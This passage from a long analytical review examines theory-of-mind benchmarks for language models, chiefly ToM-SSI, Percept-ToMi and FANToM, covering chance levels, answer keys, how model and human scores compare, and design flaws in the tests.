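A model that doesn't think ahead may wrongly choose Material Source, because it would help A1 and A0 is out of earshot. To avoid this mistake, A2 has to expect A1 to pass it on to A0. A1 wants to share by default, is standing next to A0, and knows that A0 started without Material Source. A2 is therefore reasoning about what A1 believes A0 knows, which is one level deeper than the belief question in CMCC.

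But a model can get the right answer without any of this, by picking something that A1 lacks and A0 already has. The formula works the same way. It contains no positions and no prediction of what A1 will do, so it would still give Art Piece Title if A0 were on the far side of the gallery. *What Do Theory-of-Mind Tasks Actually Measure* argues that a simpler process of this sort should not be enough to pass a valid test. It would help to add a second version of each scene in which A0 stays too far from A1 to talk to her. Material Source would then be as good an answer as Art Piece Title, and a model that understood why Material Source was risky in the original scene should now treat it as safe.

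The belief question is also easier than it looks. It asks about a second-order belief, as in CMCC, but nobody has spoken, so A0 still knows exactly what the prompt lists for her. On the other hand, the prompt contains nothing that A2 doesn't know, because everyone can see A0 move.

*SOTOPIA-TOM* (YS, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar conflict in live conversation. Each of its 160 workplace scenarios has three to five agents, all run by the same language model, who hold facts that they may tell some colleagues and must keep from others. In one, a human resources officer has to help plan layoffs without revealing that a particular employee is on protected leave. The agents can write to everyone, send a private message or stay silent, and they also have to ask the right colleague for what they need. A2 can only speak, but she has to work out for herself which piece is safe to share,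 whereas the agents in *SOTOPIA-TOM* are told which facts to share and which to protect.

### Is there only one rational answer?

ToM-SSI's answer key assumes that agents choose the option with the highest utility. Its movement formula gives learning and sharing equal weight and ignores distance.

Other work on predicting behaviour does take into account how far an agent has to walk. According to *AGENT* (2021), a test of whether models share infants' intuitions about other agents, a rational agent weighs the reward of reaching a goal against the effort of getting there. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023), which infers people's goals from descriptions of what they do, starts by assuming that people are more likely to choose nearby goals.

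Adding distance to ToM-SSI's formula could change the answer in some layouts. If A0 in the design studio were eight cells away instead of four, A2 would do better to approach A3 if the formula subtracted more than a quarter of a piece of information for each step.

The layouts of the other four tasks avoid this. In the CMCC template, the agent who still needs something and the nearer talker are on opposite sides of the target agent, at equal distances from her. In PCC, OC and MC, the target agent speaks from where she is, so distance doesn't matter.

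How A2 weights her desires doesn't affect the answers either. In the newsroom and at the bake sale, A2 already knows everything, so only sharing matters. In the art gallery, Art Piece Title is the only option that helps A1 without any risk of helping A0, so it is the best choice however much A2 cares about each aim. The formulas give defensible answers in the scenes that ToM-SSI uses, though they would not settle every possible scene.

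People do not always choose the best option, and *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* treats them as only approximately rational, with better actions more probable but not certain. Under a typical rule, the chance of choosing an option is proportional to e^(βU), where U is the option's utility and β sets how reliably the person picks the best one. At the bake sale, approaching A0 has a utility of 1 and the other two options have 0. A2 therefore approaches A0 58% of the time with β = 1 and 91% of the time with β = 3. A0 is the most likely choice in both cases, so the answer key is right, but a multiple-choice question cannot show whether a model considers A0 nearly certain or only a slight favourite.

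### How often would a guess be right?

The chance level differs between tasks because the number of options and the number of right answers differ. The figures below assume that questions about information offer all four pieces as options, that the model guesses at random, and that its three guesses are independent.

| Task | Percept | Belief | Intention | All three (PBI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMCC | 1 in 2 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 3 | 4.2% |
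| PCC | 1 in 2 | 2 in 4 | 2 in 4 | 12.5% |
| OC | 1 in 2 | 2 in 4 | 1 in 4 | 6.3% |
| MC | 1 in 2 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 4 | 3.1% |

The smallest model that Bortoletto and colleagues tested, Llama 3.2 1B, had PBI scores of 4.5%, 11.2%, 6.2% and 3.0% on these tasks, almost exactly what guessing would produce. On the belief question in PCC and OC, however, the model was right 36% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

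A PBI score of 12% is therefore no better than chance in PCC but about four times the chance level in MC. A model can also raise its odds by ruling out impossible options. In the sandwich example, A0 cannot say Salad because she doesn't know it, so a model that rules out Salad has a two-in-three chance of guessing the PCC intention question correctly and a one-in-three chance in OC.

Each model's percept accuracy is exactly the same on PCC and OC, and so is its belief accuracy. The most likely explanation is that the two tasks share their percept and belief questions and differ only in what A0 wants and what she will say. If so, a model that misreads who heard A2 loses marks on both tasks for the same mistake.

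## How did models and people score, and what do the scores measure?

Bortoletto and colleagues gave ToM-SSI to 20 people and 17 models, although they count 15 models in their text. The people and 13 of the models took the version with pictures, and 16 models took the text version. The main measure is the PBI score, which counts a scenario as correct only if all three answers are right.

People scored between 73% and 85%, depending on the task. OpenAI's o4-mini, released in April 2025, had the highest average score among models given pictures, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest among models given only text.

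| PBI score (%) | Guessing | People, pictures | o4-mini, pictures | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMSC: target agent hears one message | 4.2 | 85.0 | 8.8 | 42.5 |
| CMCC: two others talk out of earshot | 4.2 | 78.3 | 4.0 | 13.2 |
| PCC: one unheard message, two possibilities | 12.5 | 83.3 | 32.8 | 61.8 |
| OC: same scene, unhelpful target agent | 6.3 | 81.7 | 25.5 | 61.3 |
| MC: help one agent, obstruct another | 3.1 | 73.3 | 25.5 | 71.8 |
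| Average | 6.1 | 80.3 | 19.3 | 50.1 |

No model scored highest on every task. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 24.8% on CMCC with text, beating Claude. With pictures, Qwen2-VL 7B, a small open-weight model, had the best PCC score at 41.5% but scored zero on both movement tasks.

Bortoletto and colleagues rank the tasks by the average text-only score across models, which runs from 4.6% on CMCC to 20.3% on PCC. The ranking partly reflects how easy each task is to guess. PCC accepts two answers to two of its questions, which raises its chance level, and the average score is only 1.6 times that level. The average on MC is lower, at 12.8%, but about four times chance. The average on CMCC is no better than chance.

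All these models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, and nobody seems to have published ToM-SSI results for newer ones. Newer models do far better on some related tests. On *FANToM*, which also has a strict all-correct score, GPT-5.5 reached 67% in the rerun described in *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief*, while the best model of 2023 scored 12%. *Who Knows What* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4, with the help of an added method, answered about 95% of questions correctly on each of three other theory-of-mind tests. But GPT-4o scored between 93% and 95% with the same help. GPT-4o did badly on ToM-SSI, so a newer model may matter less there than a better procedure.

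### What the human scores can support

Each of the 20 people answered 45 questions, nine per task. At three questions per scenario, that makes 60 scenarios per task, compared with 400 for each model. The human percentages fit a total of 60, since 98.3% is 59 out of 60.

The human scores are rough because they come from so few scenarios. The 73.3% on MC is 44 out of 60, which is compatible with a true rate from about 61% to 83%. The real margin is wider, because each person contributed three of the 60 scenarios and one confused participant could get all three wrong. Claude's 71.8% with text is well within that range, so there is no clear difference between Claude and people on this task with text, although Bortoletto and colleagues conclude that models do significantly worse than people on both versions of the test.

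The comparison between people and models was also uneven. People worked through a guided example before they started and answered attention checks between tasks. Every scenario in a task was the same puzzle with different details, so people could learn from one to the next. The models answered each question with no guided example and no earlier scenarios to learn from. Nobody tested people on the text version, where Claude scored best, so those scores have no direct human comparison.

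People made most of their mistakes on the intention questions. They answered at least 96% of percept questions and 88% of belief questions correctly on every task, but got more than a quarter of the intention questions wrong on MC. Some may not have considered the risk that one artist would pass information to another. Others may have disagreed with the answer key about what a sensible person would say.

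Here are the intention scores on their own:

| Intention questions right (%) | People, pictures | o4-mini, pictures | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, text |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMSC | 85.0 | 25.2 | 49.0 |
| CMCC | 85.0 | 34.2 | 75.5 |
| PCC | 86.7 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| OC | 81.7 | 86.8 | 95.2 |
| MC | 73.3 | 74.2 | 85.2 |

On the three tasks where the target agent has to decide what to say, both models predicted her choice at least as well as people did. On those tasks, o4-mini also answered every belief question correctly, but its PBI scores were between 25% and 33% because it got only a third of the percept questions right. A reader who saw only the PBI scores would think o4-mini could hardly follow these scenes.

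The two movement tasks are different. On CMSC with text, GPT-4o was right 98.0% of the time about whether the target agent heard the message and 98.8% of the time about what she still lacked, but it named the right person for her to approach only 41.2% of the time. Its errors on the first two questions are too rare to explain its low score on the last.

### Forgotten knowledge and missed relaying

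To find out what was going wrong, Bortoletto and colleagues read CMCC and MC replies from Llama 3.2 11B, a fairly small open-weight model from Meta. With pictures, it had the best percept scores of any model on both tasks.

On CMCC, they attribute most of its belief errors to ignoring the rule that agents know what the others started with. The model then answers as if onlookers will think an agent lacks any information he does not mention. Their example is the newsroom item, where Llama's reply lists everyone's starting knowledge correctly but concludes that A3 still lacks Press Release "because A3 did not communicate it". The reply does not account for A3 having just heard it from A1, so the error is at least as much a failure to update what A3 knows as a failure to remember what A3 knew.

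Many models seem to have made this mistake, which leads to the same wrong option every time. On the CMCC belief question, ten of the 16 models tested on the text version scored below 5%, when guessing would give 25%. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, scored 24.5%, higher than much larger models, apparently because it was guessing while they repeated an error. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro did well, with 75.8%.

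Bortoletto and colleagues then looked at CMCC scenarios in which Llama 11B got the percept and belief questions right but the intention question wrong. They found that it had usually recalled the target agent's knowledge incorrectly. At the bake sale, for instance, A2 starts with all four pieces, but the model's reply omits Price Tag from the pieces she knows and sends her to A1 to learn it. However, this diagnosis rests on at most four scenarios with pictures and none with text, because Llama 11B answered only 1.0% of the 400 CMCC belief questions correctly with pictures and none with text.

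On MC, they found that Llama usually took account of whom the target agent wanted to help. When it failed, it overlooked that the person being helped can pass the information on. In the art gallery example, Llama has A2 tell A1 about Material Source, which A1 can then repeat to A0. Llama's reply never mentions this risk. But it also wrongly states that A1 already knows Art Piece Title, which leaves Material Source as the only useful thing to say. The model might therefore have gone wrong even if it had considered relaying.

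Other models' scores are better evidence that models overlook relaying. With text, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.2 90B answered every MC belief question correctly, so they could identify the piece that the obstructed agent was missing. But they got only 4.2% and 3.2% of the intention questions right, while guessing would give 25%. Both therefore favored a particular wrong answer, probably the piece that helps one agent and then leaks to the other.

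A reply with the right answer can also contain a mistake. Bortoletto and colleagues show a successful MC reply about speakers at a tech conference, in which Llama correctly predicts that A2 will tell A1 about the Q&A Session. The reply describes the Q&A Session as the only piece A1 is missing, but A1 also lacks Future Trends. It rules out options that would benefit A0 but doesn't mention that A1 might repeat anything.

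### The percept fact never changes

In every ToM-SSI layout, the fact behind the percept question is true. The target agent always hears the message in CMSC, the two talkers always hear each other in CMCC, and the listener always hears the speaker in PCC and OC. In MC, the two agents can always talk after the move. The program that generates the scenarios never puts a listener out of range, so whether the right answer is "yes" or "no" depends only on the question's wording.

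A model could therefore ignore the grid, assume that every message gets through, and score 100% as long as it handled the wording. If it assumed that no message got through, it would score 0%. The 50% chance level applies only to a model that guesses separately each time. A model that always answered "yes" or always answered "no" could also score 0% or 100% if all the wordings had the same right answer.

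With pictures, GPT-4o got none of the 400 MC percept questions right, while with text it got 93.2%. Guessing would not produce 0 out of 400, so the model must have answered wrongly in a systematic way, most likely by treating the two agents as too far apart in every scene. With text, Gemma 2 9B scored 99.0% on CMSC and 99.2% on MC. These scores are just as hard to interpret, because Gemma may have read the grid well, or it may have answered as if people hear what others say.

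A model that cannot make out the picture will also score well below 50%. Suppose it applies the hearing rule correctly but places two agents in random cells of a six-by-six grid. Of the 630 pairs of cells, 110 are adjacent, so it will judge that the agents can hear each other only 17% of the time. On a seven-by-seven grid the figure is 13%. On CMSC with pictures, GPT-4o scored 14.2%, o4-mini 14.8% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 16.5%. These scores are about what a model would get if it applied the rule correctly but could not tell where the agents were, even though they are lower than guessing would give.

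If the listener had been out of range in half the scenes, the same model would have been right about most of those and scored near 50% overall. Nobody would then mistake its difficulty for a specific inability to tell who can hear whom.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro all scored lower on text-only percept questions in PCC and OC than in CMSC, CMCC and MC. Claude's score fell from between 75% and 85% to 64.5%, GPT-4o's from at least 88% to 60.0%, and Gemini's from at least 44% to 12.8%. There are two likely reasons. In PCC and OC the speaker stands diagonally from the listener, whereas in the other layouts the two are in line, so a model that fails to count diagonal cells will go wrong only in PCC and OC. The listener also walks away after hearing the message, so a model that uses everyone's final positions instead of their positions when the message was spoken will answer that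 she missed it.

### Does one answer depend on another?

One question can be a control for the next only if a mistake on the first would normally lead to a mistake on the next. One way to check this is to suppose the message did not get through and see whether the right answers change.

| Task | If the percept fact were false, would the belief answer change? | Would the intention answer change? |
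|---|---|---|
| CMSC | Yes, she would lack a second piece | Yes |
| CMCC | Yes, the talkers would keep their gaps | Yes, all three options would tie |
| PCC | No | No |
| OC | No | No |
| MC | No | A second answer would become as good |

In the sandwich example, A1 starts with Bread and Salad, and A2 tells her about Tomato or Meat. Even if A1 fails to hear, A0 will think that A2 said one of the two things A1 lacked. A helpful A0 will still offer Tomato or Meat, and an unhelpful one will still offer Bread, which A1 already knew about. So on the PCC and OC tasks, the percept question tests something that the other questions do not require.

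This explains why Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on OC with pictures, got 18.8% of percept questions right but 99.8% of belief questions and 97.8% of intention questions. In at least 315 of the 400 scenarios, it was wrong about who heard but right about both belief and intention. These answers can be consistent, because a model can conclude that A1 heard nothing and still work out that Bread is the safe thing to say.

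The same independence explains why Qwen2-VL 7B beats o4-mini on PCC. With pictures, o4-mini answered 100% of the belief questions and 95.5% of the intention questions correctly, against 71.0% and 65.8% for Qwen. But Qwen answered 85.0% of the percept questions correctly, against 33.5% for o4-mini. Qwen's percept answers gave it the higher PBI score, although neither model needed to know what the percept questions ask to answer the other two kinds.

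Belief questions are not always a good control for intention questions either. On CMCC with text, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 3.2% of belief questions and 76.2% of intention questions correctly. If its intention answers had assumed that both talkers still had their gaps, there would have been no reason to prefer the third agent, and its intention score should have been near 33%. The belief question, which asks what two people are missing "respectively", may have been confusing. Or Haiku may have followed a simple rule, such as approaching whoever was left out of the conversation, which gives the right answer in every CMCC scenario without considering what anyone believes.

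### Comparing the PBI score with what independence predicts

Comparing a model's PBI score with the product of its three accuracies also shows whether its mistakes tend to occur in the same scenarios. If mistakes on one question were unrelated to mistakes on the others, the score would be close to the product. If they tended to occur together, so would the right answers, and the score would be higher.

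Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on CMSC with text fit the first pattern. Its accuracies were 85.2%, 100% and 49.0%, whose product is 41.7%, and its PBI score was 42.5%. Because it got every belief question right, its scores also reveal how often the percept and intention answers were right together. Three other models had perfect belief scores on this task, and the same calculation works for them:

| CMSC, text | Intention right when percept right | Intention right when percept wrong |
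|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50% | 44% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 48% | 50% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 35% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 17% | 16% |

Whether the model answered the percept question correctly made almost no difference to its intention answer. This is surprising because CMSC is one of the two tasks where the percept matters.

One explanation is that each question is asked in a separate prompt and nothing carries over between them, so a model may misread the table in different scenarios for different questions. The other is that the wording causes the wrong percept answers. A model may answer "Is the statement false?" incorrectly even when it has correctly inferred that A2 heard. Under either explanation, researchers cannot tell from the percept score what the model took A2 to have heard when it answered the intention question.

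GPT-4o with pictures shows the second pattern. On CMSC its accuracies were 14.2% for percept, 35.5% for belief and 26.2% for intention. If its answers were unrelated, it would have got all three right in 1.3% of scenarios (the product of the three accuracies), but its PBI score, the share it did get all right, was 9.5%. Its intention answer was right at least two-thirds of the time when its percept answer was right, and at most one-fifth of the time when its percept answer was wrong. o4-mini's answers were linked in the same way, with a PBI score of 8.8% against a product of 2.6%. GPT-4o mini's answers were not, with a PBI score of 7.8% against a product of 7.7%.

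GPT-4o's and o4-mini's answers are probably linked across questions because the models could make out some pictures and not others. All three prompts include the same picture, and Bortoletto and colleagues ran every model at temperature 0, where it picks the most probable next word each time, so its replies are fairly stable. A model that misreads a picture once will probably misread it again. Every question may also be easier on small grids. Both explanations account for the link without any information passing from the percept question to the intention question.

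For models like these, a wrong percept answer probably reflects a misread scene when the scene is given as a picture, but often may not when it is given as text. The percept score may therefore measure different things in the two versions of the test.

Comparing the product of a model's scores with its PBI score is least useful when the model is nearly perfect on two of the questions. Claude's scores on OC with pictures have a product of 18.3%, close to its PBI score of 18.8%, but with belief and intention near 100% the two figures could hardly differ. The human scores have the same problem. On CMSC, OC and MC, people's PBI scores equal their intention scores, so nobody predicted the right action after getting an earlier question wrong. A chain from percept to belief to action should produce this pattern, but people made at most three mistakes on the first two questions in any of these tasks,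 so there were few chances to see an exception.

On MC with pictures, o4-mini chose the safe piece of information in 76% of the scenarios where it correctly answered that the two agents could talk, and in 73% of those where it got that question wrong. The other piece is unsafe only because the agents could talk. If o4-mini's percept answers reflect how it understood the scene, it was mostly picking something that one agent lacked and the other already had, which is scored as correct, without relying on reasoning about what one would tell the other.

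Bortoletto and colleagues also report a PB score, which requires only the percept and belief answers to be right, and show that accuracy falls from percept to PB to PBI. Some of this fall is arithmetic, because requiring another right answer can never raise the score, whatever order the questions are added in. For o4-mini on OC, accuracy falls from 33.5% to 25.5%. If the intention question came first and the percept question last, it would fall from 86.8% to 25.5%, and the percept question would look like the difficult step. Accuracies on the individual questions are more informative here: o4-mini scored 33.5% on percept, 100% on belief and 86.8% on intention.

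Requiring consistency is still a reasonable aim. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) argue in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* that success on ordinary benchmarks does not establish that a language model has a causal model of how mental states produce behaviour, which theory of mind is supposed to involve. They test whether it has such a causal model, and whether that model is coherent and applies consistently across settings, even if it differs from the human one. The PBI score attempts to measure something similar. But three right answers show a consistent model of the scene only if each answer would have changed had the others changed, and this is not true on PCC and OC.

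### Wrong answers or unreadable ones?

Gemini 2.5 Flash scored below chance on every question in every task, with or without pictures, and never above 24%, so its scores need a separate explanation. With text, it got 7.2% of CMSC belief questions right, while the older Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro got all of them right. Its intention score on that task was zero.

A model with a fixed misunderstanding can score near zero on one question, as several did on CMCC beliefs, but it would need a different misunderstanding for nearly every question to score near zero throughout. More likely, the scoring program could not find many of the model's answers. ToM-SSI instructs models to put the letter of their answer between a pair of tags, but one of the printed Llama replies ends with "Answer" in bold and no tags. Gemini 2.5 Flash also reasons at length before it answers, so it may have hit a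 length limit before giving a letter.

*LLM-judge output parsing* describes how MedVision, another benchmark, dealt with the same problem. MedVision's published scores count an answer only if it is inside the required tags, so a model that writes the right answer in bold instead gets no credit. Its developers therefore have a second language model reread every reply and find the answer wherever it is. The difference between the two scores shows how much of a model's apparent failure was due to formatting. Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores on ToM-SSI are poor evidence about its theory of mind until someone runs the same check there, which would be easy because the evaluation programs that Bortoletto and colleagues released can save each model's full replies.

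Formatting is much less likely to explain the low percept scores of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because both used the same tags for belief questions about the same pictures and got nearly all of those questions right on three tasks.

### The case for a synthetic test, and what would improve it

Bortoletto and colleagues accept that a grid is simpler than the real world but argue that this does not affect the abilities they want to test. A simple scene keeps common sense out of the test and makes it easier to notice when a model describes something that isn't there. Still pictures also avoid a problem with video, where a model that samples only some frames can miss the one that matters. Bortoletto and colleagues make this argument for "the current state of research", so its strength depends on how good models are at other tasks.

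The argument is sound as far as common sense goes, but the scores show that the grid added other difficulties. A person or model can understand other minds well enough and still fail to find two labels in a picture, forget that diagonal cells count, or misread a question about whether a statement is false. These difficulties would be much easier to remove from a synthetic test than from a realistic one, because a program writes the scenarios and can write different ones.

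The most useful addition would be a second version of each scenario, with the listener out of range. In the design studio, for example, A1 could say "Feedback Loop" from three cells away from A2. A2 would not hear it, and its best move would be to approach A3 instead of A0. A model would get credit only if it answered both versions correctly, so it could not pass by assuming that every message arrives or that none do. PCC and OC would first have to be redesigned so that the later answers depended on whether the message arrived.

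Simple checks could resolve some doubts about the scores. Asking models which cell each agent is in would show whether their errors come from misreading the picture or misapplying the hearing rule. Reporting percept scores separately for each wording would show whether models make more errors when a question contains "false" or "not".

The best way to test whether percepts matter to later answers is to supply them. A researcher could tell the model that A2 heard the message and then ask whom she will approach. If accuracy rises, the model had been getting the percept wrong or failing to infer it. If accuracy stays the same, the model's errors come from a later step. GPT-4o would probably gain little on the text version of CMSC, since in 98% of scenarios it already answered correctly that A2 had heard the message. o4-mini could gain a lot on the picture version, where it answered that question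 correctly in fewer than one scenario in six.

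## Can models tell who saw or heard what, and what they therefore believe?

One way to find out where a model goes wrong is to tell it who perceived what and see whether its answers about beliefs improve. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions to Beliefs*, did this with eight language models from 2023 and 2024. In their written stories and conversations, people miss things because they have left, rather than because they are too far away on a grid, as in ToM-SSI.

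### Giving a model the right percepts

The stories come from ToMi, a 2019 collection that a program wrote from templates in the style of the Sally-Anne task. In one of them, Ella and Lucas are in a cellar with some boots in a cupboard. Lucas leaves, Ella moves the boots to the pantry, and the question is where Lucas will look for them. To build Percept-ToMi, Jung and colleagues took 300 questions about stories like this one, in which someone misses a change, and 300 about stories in which everyone sees everything. They then added a record of who perceived what each sentence describes.

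The models first had to name everyone who perceived what each sentence of a story described. The prompt contained the story and a rule that people perceive everything that happens where they are and nothing that happens elsewhere. On average, the eight models named exactly the right people for 78.1% of sentences. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 41% and Gemini 1.0 Pro 58%, while the other six scored between 77% and 94%.

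Next, Jung and colleagues attached the correct list of perceivers to every sentence and asked the belief question. In Lucas's story, the list for the sentence where Ella moves the boots includes only Ella, so the model just has to detect that Lucas is missing from it.

| Belief questions right (%) | Everyone saw: story only | Everyone saw: with list | Somebody missed it: story only | Somebody missed it: with list |
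|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eight models | 71 | 83 | 50 | 52 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 74 | 98 | 78 | 72 |
| GPT-4o | 64 | 85 | 90 | 86 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 73 | 48 | 29 | 72 |
| Llama 3 70B | 45 | 81 | 80 | 32 |

The list helped when everyone had seen everything, but the average for false beliefs barely changed because individual models changed a lot in opposite directions. Llama did better on false beliefs than on true ones without the list, and worse with it. Claude 3 Haiku showed the opposite change. If these models had used the list to work out who knew what, they should have improved on both kinds of story. The new prompt more likely changed which of the two places they tended to name.

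Jung and colleagues conclude that models are fairly good at working out what people perceive but poor at inferring from this what they believe. However, the 78.1% is an average over sentences, and most sentences don't affect the answer. Lucas's story has twelve sentences, and only the one in which the boots are moved affects where he will look. A model could get the other eleven right and still wrongly answer that Lucas saw the move.

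### Deleting what the person missed

Jung and colleagues also tried a method they call PercepToM, and its results largely answer this objection. It has three steps:

1. The model lists who perceived each sentence.
2. A short program deletes every sentence that the target agent did not perceive, according to the model's own list.
3. The model answers the question from the sentences that remain.

Three facts remain in the text for Lucas: he entered the cellar, the boots were in the cupboard there, and he then went to the porch. The pantry no longer appears.

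*Perceptions to Beliefs* tested PercepToM on the five models that were best at listing percepts. It also tested a version in which the program used the correct list of percepts to decide which sentences to delete.

| False-belief questions right on ToMi (%) | Story only | Model reasons step by step | PercepToM | Deletion with the correct list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 78 | 93 | 100 | 99 |
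| GPT-4o | 90 | 99 | 92 | 99 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 28 | 88 | 94 | 99 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 90 | 74 | 98 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 60 | 63 | 96 | 97 |

The last two columns differ only in whose list the program used, so the gap between them shows how many points the model lost through its own mistakes about percepts. Llama lost 24 points and the other four lost eight or fewer, so those four were usually right about the sentence that mattered. Claude 3 Sonnet could identify who saw the boots move and, once the move was removed from the text, where Lucas would look. But given the whole story, it was right only 28% of the time.

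Jung and colleagues compare this to weak inhibitory control, the psychologists' term for difficulty ignoring irrelevant information. PercepToM doesn't improve a model's inhibitory control. The program does the step from percept to belief through the deletion, which leaves the model with no more information than Lucas has. The model can then answer by saying where the boots are, without reasoning about Lucas at all.

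Asking the models to think step by step also helped a lot, and for GPT-4o and Llama it worked better than PercepToM. But it had drawbacks for some models. Claude 3 Sonnet fell from 89% to 61% on the stories in which everyone saw everything, which suggests that it had begun to attribute false beliefs to characters who had none.

Deletion works on ToMi because each person either perceives a whole event or misses it. In ToM-SSI, an onlooker can see two people talking and infer what they probably said. A program would have to remove their words but keep the fact that they spoke, and the model would still have to make the inference. Ordinary stories also don't come with a rule about who perceives what. *Mind the Perspective* (2026), which describes a later method that also rebuilds each character's view, gives an example of a model getting this wrong. Leonardo believes that a tree has sturdy branches,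 and a branch falls without his knowing. The model treats the fall as something he observed and wrongly updates his belief.

### Leaving a conversation and coming back

Conversations are a harder test, since nobody narrates who knows what. *FANToM* consists of 256 of them, written by an OpenAI language model, in which strangers make small talk and somebody goes off to fetch a coffee or take a phone call. While Kailey is away, for example, Linda tells David and Sally that her dog is a golden retriever. Three kinds of question follow:

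- The belief question is what breed Kailey would think Linda's dog is. The right answer is that she doesn't know. The tempting wrong answer is that she thinks it is a golden retriever.
- The answerability question is who knows the correct answer to "What is the breed of Linda's dog?" The model has to find the answer in the conversation and then work out who heard it.
- The information-access question supplies the fact that Linda has a golden retriever and asks who knows it. Here the model only has to work out who heard.

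The belief question has a free-answer format and a two-option format. Each of the other two questions has a list format, in which the model names everyone who knows, and a yes-or-no format about each person. The correct answers to all six types of question depend on who was there when Linda spoke.

Kailey doesn't know the dog's breed. Jung and colleagues label cases like hers "false belief", but she has no false belief about the dog, and the item tests whether the model can avoid attributing its own knowledge to her. In other items, a character does hold a false belief. While Gina is away, Anna explains that she got through hard workouts by remembering why she wanted to get fit. After Gina returns, Anna talks about the upbeat songs she exercises to, and the right answer is that Gina thinks music was what motivated Anna.

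*FANToM* has two all-correct scores. ALL* requires right answers to all six question types, and ALL leaves out the free-answer belief question. GPT-4, the best model in 2023 among those not trained on the benchmark, chose the right belief 73.3% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. It produced a completely correct list for only 37.8% of answerability questions and 36.4% of information-access questions. It scored 12.3% on ALL and 8.2% on ALL*. *FANToM* calls this pattern "illusory" theory of mind, meaning that a model answers some questions correctly but fails others that need the same reasoning.

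Second-order questions were no harder than first-order ones. GPT-4 correctly answered 66.7% of questions about what one person thinks another believes, compared with 63.8% of questions about what a person believes. This is probably because both questions usually have the same answer. For example, David saw Kailey leave, so he thinks she doesn't know the breed, and she doesn't. A model that can tell what Kailey knows can answer the question about David without any extra reasoning about him.

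Jung and colleagues treated these conversations the same way as the ToMi stories and called the result Percept-FANToM. On average, the eight models named exactly the right listeners for 92.6% of lines. That is less impressive than it sounds, because most people are present most of the time. In one excerpt from the paper, all three speakers hear six of the eight lines, so a model that always named everybody would score 75%.

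When somebody had missed part of the conversation, no model scored above 2% on ALL, and none reached 5% when given the correct lists. These figures are less informative than the ToMi results because a model could improve considerably on single questions and still almost never get all five types right.

PercepToM raised GPT-4o from 1.7% to 56.6% and GPT-4 Turbo from 1.7% to 30.6%, but the other three models reached only 4% to 15%. Mistakes about who heard what cannot be the main reason for these low scores, because the three models still scored between 4% and 16% when given the correct lists. Even with the missed lines removed, their accounts of who knew what differed between formats. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar result. When a program keeps track of events for the model, most of the gap on single questions closes, but the all-correct score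 still shows a separate problem with consistency.

### How far behind people are newer models?

Lukas Frei reran *FANToM* in 2026, and GPT-5.5 scored highest. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro also scored above 60%.

| All-correct score (%) | |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2023, answering directly | 12.3 |
| GPT-4, 2023, reasoning step by step | 26.6 |
| Flan-T5-XL, 2023, trained on conversations from the same set | 53.7 |
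| GPT-5.5, 2026 | 67.4 |
| People, 2023 | 87.5 |

The rise since 2023 is large, though measuring it from 12.3% exaggerates it somewhat if GPT-5.5 reasoned before answering, as current models commonly do. GPT-4's score also varied between tests. When the original researchers retested the same version in October 2023, it got 4.1% without reasoning and 14.8% with it. The Flan-T5 result limits what the score can prove, because that model was far less capable than GPT-4 but got twice GPT-4's best score after training on other conversations from the set.

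Frei used 174 of the 870 question sets, chosen to keep the original mix of lengths and difficulty. He also had a small language model, GPT-5.4 nano, grade the replies. The original grading program looked for phrases such as "does not know" and judged free answers by comparing a numerical representation of their meaning with that of the reference answer. The new grader is probably more accurate, but some of the gain since 2023 may come from it accepting answers that the old one would have marked wrong. Regrading GPT-4's old replies with GPT-5.4 nano would show how much of the gain comes from the change.

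The human score is also an uncertain benchmark. The original paper lists the 87.5% under ALL and gives no human result for ALL*. Eleven computer science students answered 32 question sets between them, so 87.5% is 28 sets out of 32, which is compatible with a true rate from about 72% to 95%. They answered only three types of question, the two-option belief question and the two requests for a list, because the researchers considered the yes-or-no questions redundant for people who had already written a list. That is reasonable, but a model has to answer those questions as well and can fail the whole set with one mistake. GPT-5.5 is probably still behind people, but 32 sets are too few to measure the gap well.

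Frei describes two opposite kinds of failure. In one conversation, Josue talks about volunteering in a remote village in Ecuador, and Nathaniel joins only afterwards. Claude Opus 4.8 answered as if Nathaniel had heard the story. In another, Tatianna describes how she has used her own difficulties to help others, and Jada replies, with Cash present, that this is turning a challenge into an opportunity. GPT-5.5 required a more explicit statement before drawing the conclusion that Frei thinks obvious. Requiring such explicitness makes models leave people out when they have to list everyone who knows something.

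The 2023 models mostly erred by including people who had missed the information. Asking them to reason step by step reduced that error, but most of them then wrongly left out more people. The newer models' caution may reflect a stronger form of the same tradeoff.

Some of the remaining errors come from flaws in the test. In one item, Collin explains his family's New Year's Eve tradition to Elena, who then leaves. Nina comes in saying that she is back, and Collin greets her as Elena. The answer key says that Collin thinks Nina doesn't know about the tradition. The model answered that he thinks she does, because he seems to have mistaken her for Elena, and that is at least as good a reading. The odd greeting probably arose because the language model that wrote the conversations was instructed that a new arrival "comes back after leaving the conversation". In one of the published samples, a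 man called Alec also announces that he is back without having been there. Frei suggests in a reply to a reader that tests of this kind may need to evaluate the reasoning behind an answer as well as the answer.

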